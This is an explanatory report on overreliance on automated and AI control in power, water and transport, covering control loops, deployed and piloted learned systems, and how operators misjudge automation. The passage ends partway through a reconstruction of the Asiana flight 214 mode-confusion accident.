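# Overreliance on automated control in critical infrastructure and how safety engineering assesses it

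## How automated control works and what safety engineers mean by risk

Automated control is equipment or software that measures a physical process and acts on it, or tells a person how to act. It holds the pressure in a water main, opens a breaker when a power line faults, and can stop a train before a flooded stretch of track. Most of it follows rules that engineers wrote, and some now runs on models learned from data. The people who run critical infrastructure (power, water, transport and the other services a society cannot do without for long) rely on this equipment all day. They are usually right to, since it reacts faster and more consistently than a person can. Overreliance means relying on it more than its reliability, the stakes and the effort of checking justify.

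Psychologists and safety engineers both help judge whether a plant relies too much on automated control. Psychologists study how operators treat the machines they supervise, while safety engineers work out the ways a plant could hurt people and how likely each one is. Both need to know which parts of the work the machine does, which depends on how the control system is built.

### The control loop

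Operational technology, as distinct from office computing, consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and signals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the basic control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a property of the process, such as pressure or temperature, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, the process responds, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

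A standard way to compute the command is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID. If $e$ is the gap between the set point and the measurement, the controller's output is

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term reacts to the present gap, the second to a gap that has persisted, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants. Anyone with these constants and the record of measurements can work out by hand what the controller should have done at any moment, which is very useful when something goes wrong.

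Some control systems use no feedback. NIST calls a system open-loop when its output follows established settings. In an example from a Washington State tip sheet on chlorinating well water, one control box starts the well pump and switches on the electrical outlet beside it, so chlorine goes in at a steady rate whenever water flows at a steady rate. The proportion stays right as long as both rates hold. If the water changes and needs more chlorine, nothing in the circuit measures the difference, so a person has to notice it and adjust the feed.

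### The layers above the loop

A large plant has hundreds of control loops. Local controllers run them, and a supervisory system oversees the controllers. Each local controller, often an industrial computer called a programmable logic controller, runs a pump, a filter or a section of line. The supervisory system is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system when the equipment is spread over a region, as with pipelines, grids and railways. On a single site, it is more often a distributed control system. The supervisory computer collects readings from the field, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and can send new set points to the local controllers, which then keep the equipment at those values.

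In a modern plant, operators supervise the control loops from a control room and are mostly outside the loops themselves. Their screens show the state of the process, its history and any alarms, and let them change a set point or switch equipment to manual mode. Many field devices, such as protective relays on power lines, can also act without instructions from the control centre.

Some processes can do enough damage that engineers add a separate protection system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. Its only function is to force the process into a safe condition, usually by shutting something off, when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers call this a trip. The common formal version is the safety instrumented system, which NIST describes as often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a fault in those controls cannot disable it. Historically, the two systems were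 physically separate, with no connection between them. Some newer products let them communicate, or combine both in one device from one vendor. This makes it easier to share information but harder to assume that the protection system is independent.

Automated control can fail or need to be switched off, and something simpler, called the fallback, then has to take over. NIST recommends designing systems to step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation with no automation.

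### Written rules and learned models

It is more useful to sort these systems by how they produce their output than by whether they count as "artificial intelligence". Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on electricity transmission and distribution, acknowledge that the term has no exact and well-accepted definition. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, defines the term broadly enough to include ladder logic, the diagram language that technicians have long used to program industrial controllers.

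Conventional automation computes its output from rules or formulas that a person wrote, such as "if the tank is full, stop the pump" or the PID equation. When the output is wrong, an engineer can, at least in principle, find the rule or constant responsible.

To build a machine-learning model, developers choose a general form and a set of past examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. A model that forecasts electricity demand might train on years of load and weather records. The techniques that Stewart and colleagues list as common on the grid include decision trees, which split cases by a series of learned thresholds, and deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of small calculations with learned weights. Once training has stopped, such a model generally returns the same output for the same input, as a formula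 does. But nobody wrote the rule it follows, and in a deep network that rule may be impossible to state briefly. A learned component is a part of a control system whose behaviour comes from this kind of training.

A large language model is a machine-learning model trained mostly on text. It answers a written prompt piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers usually add some randomness to this choice, as CISA points out, so the same question can get different answers. An answer can also be fluent but false. CISA and its partners conclude that such models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology.

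A software agent consists of one or more models and a program that turns their output into actions, such as running a query or changing a setting, then feeds the results back in and continues. The models may be language models or some other kind, so the term "agent" indicates little about how reliable the outputs are. Whatever the kind of model, the outputs have effects before anyone has read them.

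According to CISA, predictive models are typically used in the operational layers, where some newer local controllers run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies or balance loads, while language models are mostly used in the business networks above, on data exported from the plant.

### Who does which part of the work

The usual framework for describing how much of a job automation takes over from people comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A machine can take on each stage to a different extent, from not at all to completely. *What to Automate* (2013) uses the same two ideas, defining the type of automation as the stage the machine supports and the level as the division of control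 between machine and person.

Levels of automation are easiest to picture at the stage of choosing an action. Software might list the options, recommend one, act unless the operator objects within a minute, or act first and report afterwards. The table below shows three ways to divide the work of adding chlorine to drinking water.

| Stage | Dosing by hand | Advisory system | Closed-loop control |
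|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Operator tests a water sample | Analyser measures continuously | Analyser measures continuously |
| Analysing it | Operator compares the result with the target | Software | Controller |
| Choosing an action | Operator | Software proposes a dose; operator accepts or changes it | Controller |
| Carrying it out | Operator adjusts the pump | Operator enters the new dose | Pump follows the controller |

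The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does across all four stages. It rises when the machine takes a larger share of one stage or moves on into later ones. Comparing two systems is simple if one does everything the other does and more. It takes judgement if, say, one has excellent analysis but no authority to act, while the other acts on a single crude reading. A higher degree of automation also changes the person's job as well as reducing it. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, the operator in the right-hand column used to test the water and now monitors the machine that tests it.

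The most important distinction for safety is between the last two columns. An advisory system recommends an action that a person must carry out or approve, so the operator can still catch a wrong output. In closed-loop control, the system measures, selects and acts without anyone approving each action, so a wrong output affects the process directly. CISA and its partners warn that where AI acts on the controls directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise limiting such control where no human is in the loop.

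That advice has limits. NIST observes that some processes demand a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably provide. An approval step isn't possible in those processes. Where it is possible, it protects only as well as the operator checks the recommendations. If the operator accepts every one unread, the advisory system works as closed-loop control with a delay. Stewart and colleagues would base the amount of automation on the stakes: a customer's energy report can be largely automated, while a system that disconnects grid equipment on its own may need a conventional fallback and predefined conditions for manual control.

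A system can be advisory or closed-loop whether or not it is learned. For example, a neural network that forecasts tomorrow's demand for a human dispatcher is advisory, and a plain PID controller is closed-loop even though it isn't learned.

### Hazard, failure, risk, safeguard and safe state

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in a narrower sense than most people do.

- A **hazard** is a condition that can cause harm to people, property or the environment.
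- A **failure** is the event in which a part of the system stops doing what its design requires.
- **Risk** combines the probability of a harmful event with the size of its consequences.
- A **safeguard** is any device, procedure or human action that keeps a failure from ending in harm, or reduces the harm.
- A **safe state** is a condition of the process in which a given hazard can no longer cause harm.

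A hazard can exist without a failure, and vice versa. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even when every part of the plant works perfectly, and a dead bulb on a control panel is a failure that may endanger nobody.

CISA and its partners use a NIST definition of risk as a composite measure of probability and consequence. The simplest such measure multiplies the two. An event that would injure 1,000 people and happens once in 100 years has an expected toll of 1,000 × 1/100 = 10 injuries a year, the same as an event that injures ten people every year. Few people would regard the two events as equally acceptable, so the product is only a starting point for a decision.

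### A chlorine-dosing plant

One example is an imaginary waterworks that treats river water and adds chlorine before sending it to a town. Its dosing loop follows the pattern that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council recommends in *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*.

Chlorine kills bacteria and many other disease-causing organisms. Some of it is lost on the way, because it reacts with organic matter and other substances in the water; this loss is the chlorine demand. What disinfects is the remainder, the residual. Roughly,

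residual = dose − demand

Suppose the works needs a chlorine residual of 1 milligram per litre and the river water has a chlorine demand of 1 milligram per litre. The dose must then be 2 milligrams per litre, so at a flow of 50 litres per second the dosing pump must deliver 100 milligrams of chlorine per second. Disinfection also depends on contact time, so engineers multiply the residual by the minutes of contact to get a value they call C.t. Water that spends 30 minutes in a tank at 1 milligram per litre reaches a C.t of 30. The required C.t depends on the organism and on the water's temperature and acidity.

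Flow and demand both change through the day. A flow meter sends readings to the controller, which speeds up or slows down the pump in proportion to the flow. An analyser downstream of the dosing point continuously measures the residual. If rain washes leaves into the river and demand rises to 1.5, the residual at the old dose falls to 0.5; the analyser detects the drop and the controller raises the dose towards 2.5. The controller is conventional, with rules and constants that an engineer wrote, and no person approves its adjustments. Water takes time to travel from the pump to the analyser, so each reading reflects a slightly earlier dose.

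The analyser's reading also goes to the control room, where an operator is on duty around the clock. A low chlorine reading sets off an alarm there. Regulators pay close attention to low chlorine. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 604.730 Continuous Chlorine Analyzers*, for instance, requires community supplies that depend on chlorination to have analysers that can raise an alarm when the chlorine residual entering the pipes is below the limit. The imaginary works also has an alarm for high readings. When it sounds, the operator is supposed to check whether the reading is correct, then lower the dose or switch the pump to manual.

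The last safeguard is a trip, a circuit outside the controller that cuts power to the dosing pump at a threshold above the high alarm. It does this regardless of what the controller is commanding or whether the operator has responded. The trip can take its measurement from the controller's own analyser or from a second instrument, but it is separate from the controller all the way from the water to the pump only if it uses the second instrument.

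The trip stops the chlorine and leaves the water running. This is a safe state with respect to overdosing, but it creates the hazard of undisinfected water, and NHMRC warns that even short periods of poor chlorination can seriously endanger public health. Once the pump has stopped, the operator therefore has to start backup dosing equipment, switch the town to stored water or shut the works down.

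## How far automation and AI control power, water and transport

Control loops like the one in the chlorine-dosing plant handle most routine operations in power, water and transport, and nearly all of them are conventional. Learned components mostly work alongside these loops, forecasting, flagging anomalies and advising people. A few now send commands to equipment, but these are hard to judge because most accounts of them come from the companies that run or sell them.

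News reports and product pages also tend to mix existing systems with ones that people hope to build. A system is deployed if people use it in everyday work, and piloted if it is on trial on a real network. It is proposed if it exists only as a design, a research prototype or a simulation, even if its results are good.

### Power: relays, frequency control and load shedding

A grid has to match supply to demand continuously. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 50 or 60 hertz (cycles per second). If it drops far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Conventional automation guards against this, and much of it acts too fast for a person to be involved.

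Protective relays are the fastest automated controls on the power grid. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault, such as a short circuit through a fallen tree. On a high-voltage line, the relay and breaker together usually take about a tenth of a second or less. Engineers make all the human decisions beforehand, when they choose the relay's settings, and the operator learns of the fault from an alarm afterwards. Many lines also reconnect automatically after a short pause, since a fault caused by lightning often disappears once the current stops.

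Automatic generation control handles smaller and slower imbalances. Every few seconds, a computer in the control centre works out how far its area is out of balance and sends new set points to power stations. North American operators call this imbalance the area control error (ACE). In simplified form,

$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

$NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled net exports of power to neighbouring areas, in megawatts, and $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency. $B$ is a negative constant, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, that sets how much the area must help the rest of the grid when frequency departs from schedule. Suppose $B$ is −50, exports are 90 megawatts below schedule and frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of the scheduled 60. Then ACE = −90 − 10 × (−50) × (−0.02) = −100. The area is 100 megawatts short, and the computer signals the area's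 generators to produce more.

These corrections supplement a slower program, economic dispatch, which runs every five minutes in Texas. It finds the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading a line, then sends out the targets electronically. Operators watch the results and can override them. They also make decisions that the program doesn't, such as whether a line can go out of service for repairs.

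If frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset thresholds, a process called automatic load shedding. In Great Britain on 9 August 2019, several generators dropped out within moments of a lightning strike, frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and relays cut off about a million customers. People then took over from the automatic systems, and the network companies reconnected everyone within the hour.

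The British operators had no decision to make, but when frequency falls more slowly, operators can act before the relays do. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, operators had a few minutes to decide, and they ordered utilities to cut off customers while frequency was below 59.4 hertz. It stayed below that level for more than four minutes, and many generators could have tripped if it had stayed there for nine.

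Relays, automatic generation control and load shedding gave machines complete authority over some of the most drastic actions on a grid long before anyone proposed using neural networks there, and they still do. None of this equipment learns from data. This is tolerable partly because each device does a narrow job by rules an engineer can check.

### Power: forecasts, screening and assistants

Grid operators began their recent work on AI with experiments. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, described its experiments in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024). The company saw enormous potential in AI but wrote that this "will not be fully realized overnight", and it listed five needs an operator must meet to deploy AI and keep it running.

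The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand, with some 1,250 generating units. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (August 2025) is the most specific public account from a grid operator. It describes two deployed forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, individually and in total. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, that can change their consumption quickly.

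Both tools update every hour, forecasting two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven models, most of them based on decision trees, and a neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces error when the models err in different directions, but it helps much less in conditions absent from all their training data, where they may all err in the same direction.

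Staff see these forecasts in a web-based analysis tool, so both tools are advisory. If the forecasts went straight into the dispatch program, they would become part of a closed loop, even if people still described the models as "only forecasting".

ERCOT also lists a tool for finding errors in market prices among its existing uses, although the details show that it was still under development. ERCOT was building it because the rule-based checker then in use could miss some price anomalies for more than six months. Most anomalies came from wrong data going into the economic dispatch program. So a conventional system with traceable rules can also go wrong for a long time without anyone noticing if nobody checks its inputs.

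The other uses the paper lists are proposals. One is to help with contingency screening, in which software simulates the loss of each line or generator in turn and checks whether the remaining equipment would be overloaded. The full calculation takes so much computing that ERCOT has to limit how many cases it studies in real time, and a learned model might speed it up. Others are to detect the source of oscillations on the grid, forecast unplanned outages, and use language models to suggest actions in an emergency. ERCOT calls its assessment of these uses preliminary. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what models do. It also says that much of its own data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and that few of its staff are prepared to build such tools.

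Researchers have got further with screening in the laboratory. Stewart and colleagues describe neural networks that approximate the results of power-flow optimisation in much less time. They also describe hybrids in which a network proposes an action and a physics-based calculation checks it. The check matters because a network can return an answer that breaks a voltage limit.

Language models need this kind of support even more. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, built software agents that hand calculations to trusted engineering tools. One agent tried to fix simulated grids that would violate their operating limits after an equipment failure. It repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by 52.3%. That performance might be useful to an engineer who reviews each proposal, but it isn't close to good enough for running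 a grid unsupervised. The agents reliably chose tools, retrieved information and explained results, and a separate check limited what they could report.

AI assistants in control rooms mostly handle text and alarms. Operators at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, have traditionally read through many outage reports under time pressure to judge each outage's effect. In 2025 they were piloting an assistant called OATI Genie. According to Stewart and colleagues, it picks out the relevant terms, links them to weather and equipment data, and explains the result in ordinary language. It operates no equipment, but it influences which facts an operator looks at, so an omission could matter as much as an error.

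In Jiaxing, eastern China, the local branch of State Grid uses a "virtual chief dispatcher" named Qihang. China Daily (2025) reports that a dispatcher, Cai Yunjie, used it to deal with a tripping fault one morning. Qihang raises alerts, makes phone calls in a synthetic voice, drafts switching tickets with one click and sends out work orders automatically. It is advisory for the electrical equipment, because Cai handled the fault. For work orders it is closer to closed-loop, since it can send out a crew without a dispatcher writing the order.

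Stewart and colleagues found that utilities use generative AI mainly for office work, chiefly customer service, drafting and internal search. One of their more technical examples is a chatbot at Southern California Edison that helps engineers troubleshoot the company's telecommunications network. Some of the office uses also have operational consequences. For example, a false automated message about an outage could cause alarm while crews are trying to restore power.

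### Closed-loop AI on the grid

Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the industry was still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation, but they cited Entergy Louisiana as a successful case of closed-loop AI. The company uses data from smart meters to predict which local transformers are about to fail, so that crews can replace them. It reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption.

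This is weaker evidence of closed-loop AI than it looks. The figures come from the company and the trade press. More importantly, the description combines two functions. Predicting transformer failures is advisory, because a crew then does the replacement. Rerouting power around a fault is closed-loop, but utilities have long done that with conventional switching logic. The account doesn't separate the outages that each function prevented. The machine-learning component may well be valuable even if it doesn't control any switches.

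In Xinchang County in eastern China, solar panels on the local network sometimes produce more power than the area uses, and the surplus flows back towards the main grid. The regional State Grid company is piloting a dispatch agent there that was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and adjusts itself based on a score. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), solar output surged on 12 June 2026 and the agent issued commands to stop hydropower units. It also changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines, and the reverse flow ended.

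If that account is right, a learned component chose the actions and started them on a working grid. But Xinhua Silk Road does not report whether a dispatcher approved the commands, which generators and lines the agent is allowed to control, or what happens if it issues a bad command. It reports a solar forecast accuracy of 97.2% and says the use of local renewable energy rose by about 32% over the previous year. The accuracy figure does not measure how good the switching is. The 32% rise could be due to the agent, a sunnier year or new batteries, since there is no comparison with a similar area that lacked an agent.

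The largest claim concerns a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River in Sichuan, whose owner launched an AI platform for forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading in July 2026. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) gives measured results only for forecasting. A company official says the model cut the time needed to predict river inflow and plan operations from one or two hours to about ten minutes, and made inflow forecasts around 5% more accurate. "Dispatch" could mean that the platform drafts a schedule for people to approve or that it adjusts the turbines itself, which would be a much higher degree of automation.

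Gao Hongchao, who works on China's national research project on virtual power plants, is more cautious. He told Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that operators there mostly use AI in dispatch to assist decisions, because current legislation cannot assign responsibility for a tool's errors. If he is right, either Xinchang is an exception or the news report left out a person in the loop. A change in liability rules might then move dispatch towards closed-loop control faster than a better model would.

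A virtual power plant is a group of batteries, car chargers, factories and other small resources that an operator coordinates as if they were one power station. China's virtual power plants had a maximum adjustable capacity of 20.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua, which describes them as powered by AI. This figure can mislead as a measure of AI control because it includes all the supply and demand the plants could shift by any method. Gao, who works in this field, said the integration of AI into the plants was at "a very early stage".

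At car charging stations linked to these plants, the plan is for AI to schedule charging and discharging within limits the owner sets, such as a minimum driving range. This is closed-loop control with clear limits. A bad schedule could cost the owner some money or wear the battery, but the schedule can't leave the car empty as long as something other than the model enforces the minimum range.

More ambitious designs are still proposals. *Large language model based power dispatch agent* (2026), a paper partly funded by the Guangdong Power Grid Company, describes a framework for agents that would carry out various dispatch tasks and discusses the gap between current technology and what the job requires.

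Another reason for caution is technical, as control agents often perform worse outside the simulation that trained them. AI World's *Where the grid stops being a benchmark* (2026) summarises work by Shi and colleagues, who collaborated with the New England grid operator and tested reinforcement-learning agents for voltage control on three benchmark grids. The agents' performance fell sharply when the network changed shape or behaved differently from the model they had trained on. Real grids change in these ways all the time, because crews switch lines out for repairs and customers install solar panels. Ahmadi and Aly add in a 2026 review, also summarised by AI World, that these methods scale poorly and have no formal guarantee of stable operation. By contrast, engineers can often prove that a simple conventional control loop is stable within a stated range of conditions.

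Nobody has a good count of how many such systems are in use. RAND Europe and the UK AI Security Institute have found that deployment in critical infrastructure is poorly visible. Idaho National Laboratory's *A.I. Analyses* list the AI functions of several kinds of grid software, but they are compiled from vendors' public claims. The laboratory warns that it has not tested these claims and that marketing may overstate what the products can do. For one of the analyses, *Energy Management Systems (EMS) AI/ML Software Landscape* (2026), a language model collected the information and staff checked the sources semi-automatically. An engineer can use these lists to see what is for sale, but would have to ask a utility which functions it has switched on and how much authority they have.

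Spending and equipment totals are also poor measures of how far AI controls infrastructure. China's power sector directly invested more than 42 billion yuan (about 6.2 billion US dollars) in digitalisation in 2025, according to industry data published by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026), but that total includes ordinary sensors and software. Stewart and colleagues note that the American meter company Itron is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Those devices are on the existing platform, and the uses that Stewart and colleagues list for the new processors are potential ones.

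### Water: slow processes and simple controllers

Operators usually have more time to respond to a failure in a water system than in a power grid. A town's storage tanks often hold hours of supply, so an operator may have until morning to fix a pump that fails in the night. Operators have less time to respond to contamination or a chemical overdose, because unsafe water can reach the nearest customers soon after it leaves the treatment plant.

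In water supply, conventional controllers do most of the routine work. A pump starts when the water in a tank falls to a set level and stops when it rises to another. Valves hold the pressure in a district, and dosing pumps work as they do in the imaginary chlorine plant. Many small works and pumping stations have nobody on site for most of the day. Alarms go to a regional control room or an on-call technician, so the time to intervene includes the drive to the site. Unstaffed sites can still depend on people to take samples, clean and calibrate the analysers, repair equipment and decide when water is unfit to send out.

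Some water utilities use machine-learning models to schedule pumps, predict demand and calculate chemical doses. South Korea's state water company, K-water, has introduced them at its Hwaseong treatment works, which it describes as autonomous. They are used there for tasks that include dosing coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle. Machine learning suits this task fairly well because the right dose depends in a complicated way on the temperature, acidity and cloudiness of the incoming water. Operators have traditionally relied on long experience and laboratory tests on jars of water to find it.

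"Autonomous" can describe different arrangements, however. A model might be free to choose any dose the pump can deliver, or it might only adjust the set point of a conventional controller within limits an engineer fixed, with a downstream instrument that raises an alarm if the treated water is cloudy. In the second arrangement, a bad prediction wastes chemicals or lowers water quality for a while, but the limits keep the error small. A safety assessor would need to know which set points at Hwaseong the model can change without approval and how far it can move them, and could not learn this from the label "autonomous" or from a figure for chemical savings.

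There is more evidence on leak detection. Utilities have long looked for leaks by measuring flow in the middle of the night, when few people use water, and by listening to pipes with acoustic sensors. Researchers now train models to find leaks using readings from existing pressure and flow sensors. A review of 53 studies by Zuñiga-Uribe and colleagues, published in March 2026, found detection accuracies between 94% and 100%. But AI World notes that most of these figures come from simulated networks, because field measurements are expensive and difficult to make. Simulated networks lack problems found in real ones, such as sensors that have drifted and closed valves that have been forgotten.

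Even with a true accuracy of 95%, most of a leak detector's flags could be false. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 pipe sections are leaking, and the detector is right 95% of the time about leaking and sound sections alike. It would flag 9 or 10 of the leaks and about 50 sound sections (5% of 990), so roughly five in every six flags would be false. An engineer could still use the flags to decide where to send someone with a listening device, but they would be a poor basis for closing valves automatically, since most closures would cut off customers unnecessarily.

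### Transport: trains, aircraft and traffic lights

Railways automated early, and they have the clearest scale for describing it. International standards define five grades of automation.

| Grade | Who drives | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with equipment that can brake the train | Driver |
| 2 | Automation, from one station stop to the next | Driver, who usually works the doors, starts the train and takes over in trouble |
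| 3 | Automation | Attendant, who can work the doors and help in emergencies |
| 4 | Automation | None needed |

The equipment in grade 1 is called train protection. The driver controls the train, but the equipment calculates the distance it needs to stop and automatically applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast to obey a signal or a speed limit. By the end of 2020, US railways were using one form of train protection, positive train control, on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles (92,600 kilometres) where the law required it.

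Higher grades of automation are also in use. London's Victoria line opened with automatic driving, grade 2, in 1968, and Lille in France has run unattended metro trains since 1983. In March 2018, UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities. The total is now higher; Riyadh alone opened six driverless lines, totalling about 176 kilometres, between December 2024 and January 2025. Since 2019, the mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia, which staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

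These railways reached the highest grade with almost entirely conventional control. Engineers simplified the problem by controlling the train's surroundings, using fenced track, platform doors on many lines and signalling that keeps trains a fixed or calculated distance apart. An unattended train therefore rarely has to interpret an unfamiliar scene, the kind of task that calls for learned components. It can also usually stop when something is wrong. A stationary train is in a safe state with respect to collision, though passengers in a hot tunnel still need somebody to reach them. Control-room staff and roving technicians deal with stuck doors, evacuations and trains that won't restart.

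Aircraft can't stop and wait, so more of the work remains with people. An autopilot is a closed-loop controller that holds a height, heading and speed or follows a route. On airline flights it does most of the flying from a few minutes after take-off until the approach. The pilots choose the targets, watch the instruments, talk to air traffic control and take over when needed. If something goes wrong, they may have minutes to work out the problem at cruising height, but only seconds close to the ground. On suitably equipped aircraft and runways, the autopilot can also land in fog, using conventional control.

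When two airliners get dangerously close, collision avoidance equipment on board tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The system is formally advisory, but it leaves pilots very little room for judgement because they should begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds and follow it even against a controller's instruction. Some Airbus aircraft let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, with the pilot able to override it.

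Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart mostly by instructing pilots. A conventional safety alert warns them of a possible conflict up to about two minutes ahead. Since 2011, controllers at Britain's NATS have also had a planning tool that projects flight paths up to 18 minutes ahead. Components that use machine learning are at an earlier stage. At Heathrow in 2019, NATS piloted image recognition to detect when an arriving aircraft had left the runway, which could help when low cloud hides the runway from the tower. NATS and its academic partners have also developed AI agents that direct traffic in a simulation of British airspace. The agents are still at the proposed stage, and the grid experiments are a reason to wait for results with real traffic before drawing conclusions.

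Closed-loop control is ordinary in traffic lights. Adaptive systems such as Britain's SCOOT, in use since around 1980, count vehicles with sensors in the road and use written formulas to adjust green times by a few seconds at a time. Nobody approves each change, but engineers in a traffic centre step in for crashes, roadworks and large events. Many junctions also have a separate monitor, which serves the same purpose as the trip on the chlorine pump. It checks the lamps themselves and switches the junction to flashing signals if conflicting directions both get a green light.

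Google's Green Light project uses machine learning to analyse driving data and recommend changes to traffic signal timing. The city's engineers decide whether to make the changes, so a bad recommendation affects traffic only if an engineer acts on it. By October 2023 the system was live at 70 junctions in 12 cities. Google's own estimate was that it could cut stops by up to 30%.

### Who decides, who acts and how much time there is

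The times below are typical for each function but vary a good deal between sites. Functions marked "Learned" rely on a learned component, and the others are conventional and deployed.

| Sector | Function | Who decides | Who acts | Time for a person to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Clearing a line fault | Relay | Circuit breaker | None; about 0.1 seconds |
| Power | Automatic generation control | Control-centre computer | Generator controllers | Seconds to minutes |
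| Power | Automatic load shedding | Relay, at a preset frequency | Circuit breakers | None at the threshold; sometimes minutes before it |
| Power | Battery and load forecasts in Texas (learned, deployed) | Staff, using the forecast | Staff | Minutes to days |
| Power | Fault handling in Jiaxing (learned, deployed) | Dispatcher, with software advice | Dispatcher and crews | Minutes |
| Power | Dispatch in Xinchang (learned, piloted) | Agent; dispatcher's role unreported | Hydropower units and switches | Unreported |
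| Water | Chlorine dosing | Controller | Dosing pump | Minutes to hours |
| Water | Leak detection (learned, mostly proposed) | Engineer, after a flag | Repair crew | Hours to days |
| Rail | Train protection | Trackside and onboard equipment | Brakes | None once braking starts |
| Rail | Unattended metro | Signalling and onboard computers | Train | Minutes, once the train has stopped |
| Air | Autopilot | Pilots set targets; autopilot computes the response | Control surfaces and engines | Minutes in cruise, seconds near the ground |
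| Air | Collision avoidance | Onboard equipment | Pilot, or autopilot on some aircraft | About 5 seconds |
| Air | Keeping aircraft apart | Controller, with software alerts | Pilot | Up to about 2 minutes from an alert, 18 with a planning tool |
| Road | Adaptive traffic signals | Control program | Signals | Seconds to minutes |
| Road | Signal-timing advice (learned, deployed) | City engineer | City engineer | Days or longer |

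## How people misjudge what automation does

People who run an automated system, plan around it or live near it often have the wrong idea of which decisions and actions are automated. This mistake is called misjudged autonomy. Someone may overestimate the system and expect it to handle something that is left to people, or underestimate it and think that people are doing work that is automated.

Psychologists call a person's picture of a system a mental model. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partly automated cars, defines it as a representation of the system's purpose, form, functioning, state and structure. The state can change from minute to minute, so someone who generally understands a system well can still be wrong about what it is doing now.

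The consequences of a false belief about automation depend on who holds it. An operator can act on it within seconds. Managers and regulators build it into staffing, training and emergency plans, where it may do no harm for years. Among the public, it affects how people behave around a system and which rules they support. The table below shows how each group could misjudge the imaginary chlorine-dosing plant.

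| Who | Overestimates the automation | Underestimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Thinks the controller is adjusting the dose when a colleague has left the pump in manual | Thinks a steady chlorine reading means the river is steady, when the controller has been raising the dose all week |
| Managers and regulators | Think the trip will catch any overdose, although it shares an analyser with the controller | Plan for staff to dose by hand in an emergency, unaware of how often the controller adjusts the pump |
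| Public | Thinks the works needs nobody at night | Thinks a person chooses each dose |

A false belief about automation does not always lead to a bad decision. For example, someone who thinks a car can drive itself may still watch the road. Knowing exactly what a system can do also does not guarantee that a person will check it often enough.

### Mode confusion on Asiana flight 214

Many automated systems have several modes, each with its own rules for the same equipment. Mode confusion happens when an operator is wrong about which mode the system is in or what a mode does. Both mistakes happened on Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of its 291 passengers died.

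The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Besides its autopilot, the aircraft had an autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers and can hold a chosen speed. According to AIN (2014), an aviation news service, the pilots told investigators they had armed the autothrottle to keep the landing speed of 137 knots. The confusion developed in steps.

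1. The crew mismanaged the descent after agreeing to keep a speed of 180 knots until 5 nautical miles from the runway. At that point the aircraft was well above the normal approach path.
2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change speed. In this mode, the automation heads for the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation started a climb.
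3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed.
4. He then lowered the nose to descend. The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, as the air safety magazine HindSight (2014) describes, but neither of the two pilots at the controls nor the observer behind them noticed.
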